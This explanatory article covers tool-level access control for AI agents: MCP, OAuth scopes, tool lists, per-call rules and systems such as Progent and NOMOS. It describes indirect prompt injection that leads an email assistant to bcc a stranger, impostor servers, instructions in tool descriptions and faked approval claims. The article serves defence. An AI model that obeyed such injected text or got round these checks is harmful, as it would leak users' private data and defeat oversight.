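# Tool-level access control for AI agents, and the data theft and server impersonation it is meant to stop

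## How agents use tools and how they are redirected

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a loop of ordinary software. The model only produces text. The software offers it tools, such as "search mail" or "send mail", carries out its requests to use them and returns the results. Tool-level access control checks each request before it runs. A set of rules, called the policy, determines whether the request goes ahead, fails or goes to a person for approval, so even a misled agent can do only what the rules allow. These checks are meant to stop exfiltration, which is sending private data to someone not entitled to it, and server impersonation, in which a program that offers tools poses as one the user trusts.

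Suppose an email assistant has three tools: `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `send_mail(to, bcc, subject, body)`. Its user asks it to send Friday's meeting notes to Dana.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model chooses when to call them, and other code does the running. A tool call is therefore only a structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments, the values the tool is to work on. For the meeting notes, the loop runs roughly as follows:

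1. The software sends the model the definitions of the three tools together with the user's request.
2. The model answers with a proposed call, say `search_mail` with "Friday meeting notes" as its argument, and stops.
3. The software runs the search on the user's mailbox.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model proposes `read_mail` for the likeliest message and then, a round later, `send_mail` with Dana's address in `to`. When it replies without proposing a call, the loop ends.

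Most of the trouble starts when the software adds a tool's output to the model's prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends each tool's output to the existing prompt before it queries the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier calls and the contents of every message it has opened all end up in one growing text. Labels in that text mark who supplied each part, but they can be coarse. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the software returns a tool's result inside a message with the role "user", and only the block's type distinguishes it from the user's own words.

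Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, put the loop into symbols, and the notation shows where a check can go. At step *t* the model *f* receives a context *h*ₜ, which holds the request and all earlier calls and results. It produces a response *r*ₜ and a set *C*ₜ of proposed calls, which may be empty:

(*r*ₜ, *C*ₜ) ~ *f*( · | *h*ₜ)

The calls that reach the tools form a subset *E*ₜ ⊆ *C*ₜ. Their results *O*ₜ join the context to form *h*ₜ₊₁, and the next step begins. Without access control, *E*ₜ equals *C*ₜ, so every call the model proposes runs. The enforcement point is the software outside the model that every call must pass through. It applies the policy to determine which calls in *C*ₜ are included in *E*ₜ.

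### Clients and servers

Developers can write tools into an application, but many tools now come from outside it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this open standard in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. By July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

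MCP divides the work between a client, which is part of the application that runs the agent, and a server, which offers tools and carries out the calls it receives. The server can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's.

In the first, the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server answers with a definition of each tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, a definition contains a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and, optionally, annotations about how the tool behaves. The application passes these definitions to the model. The model never sees the code behind a tool such as `send_mail`, so it relies mostly on what the server's author wrote about it.

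The second exchange is the call itself. Once the model has settled on a tool and its arguments, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message. Leaving out some metadata, the message for Dana looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_mail",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "bcc": "",
      "subject": "Friday's meeting notes",
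      "body": "..."
    }
  }
}
```

The server acts on the message and returns a result, often a line of text, which goes into the context like any other.

### Instructions in a stranger's email

Redirection means making an agent that works for one person serve someone else's aim. Suppose the search for Friday's notes also returns a stranger's message that asks the assistant for a copy of the notes. The assistant opens the message to see whether it is the right one, and the stranger's text enters the context. If the model follows it, the next call is `send_mail` with Dana's address in `to`, the notes in `body` and the stranger's address in `bcc`. Dana still gets the notes, so the task looks finished to the user.

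Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in content that a model would later retrieve, and showed that this worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They singled out email as an active way to deliver such text, because an attacker can send it to the victim without waiting for a search to find it. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read mail, access personal data and send mail. The assistant in the example can be attacked this way because it holds private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, which is all an attacker needs to steal data.

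The stranger's text could also lead the model to search the mailbox for something unrelated, such as a contract, and mail it away. That attack would leave a trace in the choice of tools, because forwarding meeting notes doesn't require a second search. Adding a hidden copy leaves no such trace, because the attacker keeps the tool that the task requires and changes one argument. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking. The text also doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A message that presents the extra recipient as normal office procedure would fit that description.

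### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and a carelessly written site runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by giving the database the command and the user's input separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from other text. Developers can put markers around an email or warn the model about it, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes these measures as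 useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role labels affect models' internal states. They trained simple classifiers on those states, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn to detect only the label. They then labelled text written by real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still rated it 76 to 88 per cent "user" and never more than 20 per cent "tool", so the style of the text outweighed its label. The "user" rating also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command stayed the same and only its framing varied. The success rate rose from 2 per cent when the command's "user" rating was lowest to 70 per cent when it was highest. The four models had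 between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger ones.

One response is to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. Ordinary models convert both into embeddings, the lists of numbers they compute with, in the same way. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the data embeddings so that the two kinds differ from the start. Models altered this way separate instructions from data better, but not completely.

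Newer models are also much harder to fool. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Current assistants therefore don't obey every email they open, but these low rates apply only to the attacks tested. When Ye and colleagues tried ordinary injections on a set of agents, the attacks succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts for all but one of the models. When they added fabricated reasoning to support the same command, the rate was 56 to 70 per cent across all the models. An attacker can also send another email at almost no cost, so even a small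 success rate per attempt is a problem for a service with millions of mailboxes. In December 2025, OpenAI judged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### The confused deputy

If nobody can promise that the model will resist, it helps to understand why its mistakes do so much damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains this with an older idea from computer security and a story about a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler wrote its debugging output over the records.

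The compiler had the right to write to that file but the user did not, and the compiler used its right on the user's behalf with no way to detect the difference. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's having authority from two sources, its operators and the user, and being unable to keep them apart. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. If users must supply a capability instead of just a file name, they cannot direct the compiler to a file they have no right to write to.

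The email assistant closely fits the confused deputy pattern. It has the user's authority over the mailbox and uses it to send mail to an address supplied by a stranger. David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to limit what its confusion can cause.

### The wrong server behind the right tool

Hardy briefly mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse, which is a program that isn't what its user thinks it is. A program runs with the authority of the person who runs it, and a Trojan horse exploits that authority. The second route of redirection is of this kind.

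Suppose no stranger has written anything the model reads. The model does what the user asked and proposes `send_mail` with Dana's address, an empty `bcc` field and the notes. The client delivers the call to a server that the user believes is the mail provider's, but somebody else wrote it. The server receives the full text of the notes as an argument of the call, so it can send them to Dana, keep a copy for its author and report success. The model has made no mistake, and inspecting the arguments would not reveal the theft because they are all correct.

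Names in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do little to expose an impostor. A tool's name need be unique only within its own server, and the specification warns developers not to rely on a server's name to tell servers apart, since two servers may have the same one. Clients must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but this rule depends on the client knowing which servers to trust, and an impostor can pass itself off as one of them. MCP also cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, so that work falls to whoever builds the application. In Codex, for example, Bolin reports that the sandbox restricting access to files and the network covers only the agent's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails, which the attacker controls if the server is false.

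An attacker can also combine the two routes. A server's author writes the descriptions that the model reads, and can put instructions in them. A weather forecast server could therefore influence how the model uses the genuine `send_mail`, even if nobody asks about the weather.

### What the defender assumes

A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do, and the one in Li and colleagues is a reasonable template for the field. The attacker can place any text in documents, web pages, tool outputs and tool descriptions, at several steps of the same task, but cannot alter the user's request, the model itself or the enforcement point, which they call the trusted execution controller. They do not assume that the model resists. For planning purposes, it may be fooled every time, and the worst case, as David C points out, is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.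 Without a check on its calls, the email assistant would let anyone who can email the user search the user's mailbox and send mail in the user's name.

The request names only Dana. Under these assumptions, software that compares the request with the proposed call can detect a second recipient, even if the model has been persuaded that the recipient is legitimate. The software must not take its rules from the email, because the stranger could then rewrite them. The second route assumes that the attacker also controls a server. The enforcement point must then check the call's destination as well as its contents before the call is sent, because it cannot retrieve the notes afterward.

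The assumption about the request is probably the easiest to break in practice. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks in which the victim copies text containing the attacker's instructions from a web page and pastes it into the conversation. The user really did submit the resulting request, but the attacker wrote part of it. A check that compares each tool call with the request would therefore accept the attacker's address as one the user had asked for.

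## Where a limit can be placed: prompt, server, tool or call

Access control limits what a misled assistant can do by specifying who may do what to which object, and under which conditions. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the "who" a principal, the entity that receives authorisations and is accountable for their use. A permission is one form of access, such as reading a file rather than writing to it. OpenID (2026) applies a similar scheme to MCP tool calls and names the parts subject, action, resource and context. When the assistant mails Friday's notes, the subject is the assistant acting for its user, the action is sending, the resource is the notes, and the context includes the user's request that Dana receive them.

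Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). They also recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything nobody has considered stays forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

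For the notes task, least privilege would mean permission to search for and read a few messages and to send one message to one address. How close a system comes to that depends on where the limit is placed, because a limit can distinguish two calls only if they differ in something it inspects. For example, a legitimate call that sends the notes to Dana and a hijacked call may be identical except for the stranger's address in `bcc`, so a limit must inspect that field to tell them apart.

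| Where the limit sits | What it acts on | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model's choice of calls | The model itself |
| Filter on incoming text | Emails and other tool results, before the model reads them | Scanning software |
| Consent to a server | The token that the client presents | The server, after one approval |
| List of permitted tools | The tool's name | The client, a proxy or the server |
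| Rule on each call | The tool's name, its arguments and the circumstances | The client, a proxy or the server |

### Instructions and filters

A developer can write into the prompt that the assistant may send mail only to people the user has named. This takes almost no work, and the rule correctly separates legitimate calls from hijacked ones. But only the model enforces it, and the model is what the attacker is trying to mislead. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, against an agent protected only by written safety instructions, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67 per cent. Microsoft ran the test internally and published it alongside its own toolkit for checking calls, so the figure is weak evidence about models in general.

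A filter works earlier, on the text that comes in. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted and scanning it for excessive length, forbidden keywords and signs of injection. Such a filter could remove the stranger's email before the assistant opens it and leave the rest of the mailbox alone. But it runs before the assistant makes any call, so it can check only how the message is worded. A request to copy one more person on the notes may be worded the same way whether it is a colleague's routine request or a stranger's attack. The agency expects only partial protection from the MCP-aware products now available. A filter also doesn't limit what the assistant can do, so a message that gets past it could exploit any of the assistant's powers.

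### Consent to a whole server

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. Its rules on permission are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). They build on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. Authorization is optional in MCP. Where developers adopt it for a server that clients reach over the web, it works like this:

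1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the code 401 and should name the scopes that the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`.
2. The client opens a browser page on which the user approves access, and an authorization server issues an access token.
3. The client attaches the token to every later request. The server must verify that the token is valid and meant for that server.
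4. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse it with the code 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask for a new token with more scopes.

Suppose the mail server defines two scopes, `mail:read` and `mail:send`. An assistant with only `mail:read` can find Friday's notes but cannot send them. If it also has `mail:send`, it can send anything to anyone. The legitimate call and the hijacked call carry the same token, so the server treats them the same way. The specification also lets a server determine the required scopes from a request's arguments, so it could require an extra scope for recipients outside the company. That would block the hijacked call until the user approved the scope for some legitimate reason, after which the scope would cover every outside recipient.

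Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a server demands new scopes, the client should request them along with all the scopes it has already requested, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. This rule never removes a scope when the task that required it ends. If a server names no scopes at the start, the client falls back on requesting everything in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It also warns that users abandon consent screens that ask for too much.

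Two recent changes make consent easier to manage but not much more fine-grained. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) reports that Cloudflare introduced optional scopes because agents request permission for everything they might do. The user must still guess beforehand what the agent will need. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) declared an MCP extension stable in June. The extension lets an organisation connect its staff to servers centrally, through the system they log in with. This spares employees repeated prompts, but the person who decides is further from the task.

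NSA describes a case in which broad consent has already caused trouble. Users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools access to all their code repositories, and malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. The agency adds that a server can often change its behavior after the user has approved it, without a new request for approval.

The main difficulty is that the mail server never receives the conversation, and better scopes would not change that. The server can verify from the token that the user has the right to send mail, but not whether the user asked for this message to go to this address, which puts it in much the same position as Hardy's compiler.

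### A list of permitted tools

A narrower limit is a list of the tools an agent may use. An assistant with only `search_mail` and `read_mail` can summarise the week's messages but cannot send anything to a stranger, even if an email misleads it. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub's setup for automated workflows as a public example. The setup runs GitHub's MCP server read-only, passes write operations to a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a list at a gateway to control which tools an agent can see.

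This suits agents that never need to send anything. The assistant in the example needs to send mail, so `send_mail` must be on its list, and the list then permits the hijacked call as well as the legitimate one.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how much it matters whether such a list is in the prompt or in software. Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain, such as payments, analytics or messaging. An agent with a role in one domain then received 200 tasks written to get it to use tools from another. Of these, 50 named the forbidden operation, 50 only implied it, 50 claimed special authority, and 50 put a harmless step before the forbidden one. For each task, the agent had between 71 and 182 tools available.

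Three models each did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools of both domains and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones by name and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy between the agent and the tools removed every tool outside the agent's domain from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

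| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt (95% interval) | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5–43.9%) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8–7.7%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4–16.9%) | 0% |

Claims of special authority worked best on Haiku. In one such task, someone claiming to be the finance chief demanded an urgent refund from an analytics agent. Haiku chose a forbidden tool in 96 per cent of these tasks without guidance and in 22 per cent with the list in the prompt. The list did not help Qwen with tasks that only implied the forbidden operation. Its rate was 52 per cent without the list and 58 per cent with it, a difference of three tasks.

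The zeros follow from the design, because a model that must choose from a list cannot choose a tool that is not on it. They also depend on correct tags. Uppala's proxy shows a tool if any of its tags matches the agent's role, so a refund tool tagged both "payments" and "analytics" would appear to the analytics agent.

The models in the first column had no instruction to avoid the forbidden tools, although Uppala writes in the abstract that they chose them at these high rates "even when explicitly instructed not to". Without that instruction, a model that picks a refund tool when someone asks for a refund is only matching the tool to the request. The software also forced the models to choose a tool every time, so they could not decline. Even the middle column therefore mixes models that ignored the list with models that might have declined if they could.

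The tasks also differ from the attack on the email assistant. In all of them the hostile text is the request itself, whereas the stranger's email arrives as a tool result and the user's request is legitimate. Some of the published examples barely look hostile. One asks an agent to update a client's record and charge the card on file, which is ordinary work that crosses a boundary between departments. Two of the models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. The percentages probably won't apply to a current assistant.

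The same written list restricted one small model almost completely and another hardly at all, and a developer could not have known in advance which model it would restrict. A list in the prompt also makes every request more expensive. Uppala estimates that one covering 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens per request.

Uppala then repeated the comparison, but let the models choose not to call a tool. The repeat used 140 ordinary requests that the agent's permitted tools could satisfy and 100 that they could not.

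| Model | Ordinary requests completed: no guidance / list in prompt / tools hidden | Impossible requests met with no call: list in prompt / tools hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% / 60.7% / 48.6% | 35% / 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% / 77.9% / 82.1% | 13% / 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% / 19.3% / 18.6% | 99% / 99% |

Much of Haiku's 11.5 per cent in the main runs seems to come from being forced to choose a tool. When it was free to decline, it almost always made no call if no permitted tool fitted, whether or not the forbidden tools were visible. The two runs can't be compared directly, however, because they used different requests and Uppala doesn't report how often the models chose forbidden tools when they were free to decline. Haiku also completed fewer than one in five ordinary requests, so some of its restraint may be a general reluctance to call tools.

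Hiding forbidden tools does not always stop a model from calling unsuitable ones. With every forbidden tool hidden, Llama still called a tool in 71 per cent of the impossible requests, and none of the tools it called could do the job. Removing `send_mail` from an assistant prevents it from sending mail, but the assistant may then do something else unwanted with its remaining tools.

With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama completed more ordinary requests than it did with the list in its prompt, while Qwen completed 17 fewer out of 140. Uppala attributes these differences to the change in which tools the models could see, since the proxy refused no permitted call.

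All the tests measured which tool a model selected, so a hijacked call to `send_mail` would have counted as obeying the limit if the agent had permission to send mail.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

Software can enforce a tool list at two points. It can leave forbidden tools out of the response to a client's `tools/list` request, so the model never receives their definitions. It can also refuse a forbidden call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. Uppala's proxy does both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to implement proper access controls, and its current revision also lets a server tailor its tool list to the caller's scopes.

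Hiding tools alone is not enough, because the tool list is only text, and the model can still write a name that isn't on it, either invented or copied from an email. If the stranger's message mentions `send_mail` to an assistant that has only the two reading tools, the assistant may still propose the call, and the server may carry it out unless the call is checked first.

Lists also go out of date. Under the July revision, clients may reuse a server's list for a stated period, which is five minutes in one of the specification's examples. If an administrator withdraws `send_mail` during that time, the client may still offer it to the model. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and Levchenko's slides show that they also urged scepticism about any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier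 result.

Refusing forbidden calls would by itself stop them from running, but the tools' descriptions would stay in the model's context, along with any instructions that a malicious server's author had put in them. The descriptions take up space and can lead the model to make calls that are bound to fail. Hiding the tools removes this text and reduces the number of refusals. Fewer refusals are better because MCP clients should pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. After a refusal, a model that is still following the malicious instructions may look for another way to do the same thing.

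### A rule on each call

A tool is hidden before the model proposes any arguments, so the decision to hide it cannot depend on them. Only a check at the call can allow `send_mail` to Dana and refuse it to the stranger. Microsoft frames the question as whether this agent may invoke this tool, with these arguments, at this time, and points out that MCP has no built-in point where this is decided. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ranks security practice on five levels. At the lowest level, agents have blanket access to tools and decide for themselves how to use them. Rules that check every call and its parameters, and refuse any call they don't explicitly permit, appear only at the fourth level.

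For the email assistant, let *R* be the set of recipients that the user has authorised. The rule allows a call to `send_mail` only if

to ∪ bcc ⊆ *R*

With *R* = {dana@example.com}, the honest call passes. The hijacked call fails because the stranger's address is not in *R*.

The check needs access to the right fields. Since July, MCP clients using the web transport have had to put the tool's name in a header outside the message body. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) presents this as a way for gateways to authorise calls without opening the body, but a gateway that reads only the name can only enforce a list of tools. Servers can also have selected arguments copied into headers, but the specification advises against this for personal information, which would include most people's email addresses. The gateway therefore has to read the body to check `bcc`.

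A person can also check each call. MCP recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, to avoid exfiltration. A user who reads the `bcc` field can catch the hijacked call without any formal rule, but must read it every time.

Even a rule that can read all of a call's arguments cannot tell some harmful calls from legitimate ones. The condition on recipients would allow a message to Dana with a confidential contract pasted into `body`. It would also allow a legitimate call to go to a server impersonating the mail provider's. Microsoft's toolkit evaluates each call separately and does not yet detect harmful sequences of permitted calls.

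The rule also depends on where *R* comes from. An administrator could set it in advance to every address inside the company, without knowing the user's request. The assistant then could not write to a client, and a hijacked copy could still go to any colleague. A set containing only Dana fits the task much better, but the software has to derive it from each request.

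## How a call is checked before it runs

A condition such as to ∪ bcc ⊆ *R* works only if software applies it to every call. This software, called the enforcement point, can be a proxy like Uppala's, a cloud gateway or a library inside the agent's own application. It does much the same job in each case.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose the assistant has proposed `send_mail` with Dana's address and Friday's notes. AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out the steps for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, in which a gateway stands between an agent and its tools. For the email assistant they would be:

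1. **Interception.** The client sends its `tools/call` message to the gateway, which holds it back from the mail server.
2. **Identification.** The gateway reads the user's identity, role and scopes from the access token that comes with the message.
3. **Parsing.** The gateway turns the message into a structured request. The user is the principal, `send_mail` is the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the values of `to`, `bcc`, `subject` and `body` are the context.
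4. **Evaluation.** The policy engine compares the request with every rule that applies to it.
5. **Decision.** The gateway forwards an allowed call to the mail server and refuses any other.
6. **Logging.** The gateway records the decision.

Identifying the user matters because a call that doesn't carry the user's identity runs with the agent's permissions, whoever the user is, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*.

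Parsing is difficult because the enforcement point has to find everything the tool will act on. The `to` field may hold several addresses in one string, and a rule that only checked whether the string contained Dana's address would accept a stranger's address next to hers. Arguments can also contain lists within lists. The checker in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extracts text from up to 32 levels of nesting and treats a call as suspicious if it has to stop before the end.

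Many systems can also ask a person to review a call. AEGIS holds a risky call as "pending" for up to five minutes while a reviewer checks it and the agent waits. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) adds the option of changing a call before it runs. For the assistant, this could mean removing the stranger from `bcc` and then sending the email. The paper also separates the enforcement point, which stops the call, from the decision point, which evaluates the rules, so several gateways can share one policy.

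The log is useful only if nobody can change it without being detected. AEGIS signs each entry and includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. The whole check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, while the model typically takes a second or more to respond.

### What the enforcement point must satisfy

In computer security, a component that decides on every access is called a reference monitor. It has three classical requirements: every call must pass through it, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers the first requirement, and their principle of economy of mechanism, which calls for a small and simple design, covers the third.

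Coverage fails when an agent can act without going through the checker. AEGIS misses calls that an agent makes outside the software AEGIS is attached to. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its checker as a proxy that users can install without changing the agent's code, but the proxy misses tools built into the agent. If the email assistant could also run programs on the user's computer, a program could mail the notes without calling `send_mail`, and the rule on recipients would not apply.

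If the agent can alter the enforcement point, a misled model can remove the rule that blocks it. AWS keeps its policies outside the agent's code for this reason. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs as part of the application, and its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes it as middleware that provides no operating-system isolation. If an agent can edit files or run code, some other barrier must therefore separate it from the policy files.

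An attacker can also get around the rules by falsifying the facts they depend on. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), one policy let an agent write to its memory without approval if a user had requested the write. The policy relied on the agent's own claim that a user had done so, and the attack succeeded under every form of approval tested.

A rule that compares two lists of addresses gives the same answer every time, and a person can read it in a minute. A check is harder to verify when a language model takes part in the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy in which a model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The user's rules then apply to those categories. Yan had the model sort ten difficult tools ten times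 each, and the action labels for five of them changed between runs. In a simulation where the rule was never to allow a certain category, the proxy failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in that category. Yan concludes that the sorter isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

### A policy for the email assistant

The following policy uses all three decisions. The software reads it from the top and applies the first rule that matches.

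```
authorised = { dana@example.com }      # the set R for this task
colleagues = all addresses at example.com

allow  search_mail
allow  read_mail
allow  send_mail  if every address in to and bcc is in authorised
ask    send_mail  if every address in to and bcc is in colleagues

refuse anything else, and any call that cannot be checked
```

Here are three versions of the message to Dana:

| `to` | `bcc` | What the software finds | Decision |
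|---|---|---|---|
| dana@example.com | (empty) | The only recipient is authorised | Allow |
| dana@example.com | lee@example.com | Lee is a colleague, but the user hasn't authorised him | Ask |
| dana@example.com | stranger@example.net | No rule matches | Refuse |

Although no rule mentions strangers, the policy's last line blocks the hijacked call. It would also block calls to a `delete_mail` tool if the server's author added one tomorrow. This is default deny, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for basing access on permission rather than exclusion.

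Products differ in how they treat calls when no policies are loaded. AgentCore's policy engine denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. Microsoft's toolkit allows every call, although it refuses a call if an error occurs during the check. Microsoft gives the example of a developer who installs the toolkit, forgets the policy files and gets a dashboard that shows the agent as "governed" while no rule is in force. The toolkit has a strict mode that denies by default, and Microsoft recommends it for production.

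### Progent: rules that change during a task

A fixed policy is awkward when an agent learns what it needs to do only as it goes along. Shi and colleagues designed Progent for this case. Each of its rules has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, a condition on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. In a slightly simplified notation, the rule for the notes would be:

```
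allow send_mail
  when { to == "dana@example.com" and bcc == "" }
  fallback return "Not allowed. Try other tools or arguments."
```

Conditions can compare numbers or test whether a value is in a list or matches a text pattern. The fallback can end the run, ask the user to decide or, by default, return an error message so the agent can continue the user's task. To check a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tries the forbid rules before the allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

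A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and can propose a new one after each tool result. That second step is risky, because the result may contain an attacker's text. Progent therefore doesn't rely on the model's judgement about whether a change is safe. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

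An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. This includes swapping one permitted recipient for another, even though the number of permitted recipients stays the same.

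In the running example of Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting. Adding these tools expands the policy, so someone must approve it. Once the agent has looked up the name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name, and this limit takes effect automatically. One of the recent messages then tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if that message leads the model to propose permission to send email, this would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

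Between approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, and it holds however badly the model is misled. But it doesn't ensure that the remaining calls are the right ones. In the example, the approved expansion let the agent post to anyone on Slack until the next update. If the lookup had returned an attacker's name, the solver would still have accepted an update limiting posts to that name, because it would also shrink the set.

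When Shi and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo, a public set of assistant tasks with planted attacks, only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so users would rarely be interrupted to approve one. But in most of their experiments, the software approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well ordinary people would decide.

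### NOMOS: written policies turned into gates

Organisations often already have written policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates such policies into rules before the agent starts work. A language model proposes the rules and ordinary software checks them. No model takes part in checking calls once the agent is running.

A NOMOS rule blocks a tool either while a condition holds or until one does. The airline policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule of the first type, blocking the tool for changing flights while the booking is in basic economy. A requirement for the customer's confirmation becomes a rule of the second type. If the fact a rule depends on is missing, the first type lets the call through and the second keeps blocking it. The software takes facts only from tool results and what the user has written, so an agent's claim that the user has approved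 a payment has no effect. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent must ask again before retrying a failed call.

Yu and colleagues found that the rules a model extracts from written policies are often unsafe to enforce as written. They ran the extraction five times on the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed by the model | 79 | 53 |
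| Proposed rules with a structural defect | 29 | 7 |
| Rules enforced after repairs, merging and a majority vote | 10 | 5 |

The clearest defect came from the shop's instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued. The software repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. Other proposed rules required the customer's confirmation before a lookup, or depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have. A larger model made similar mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

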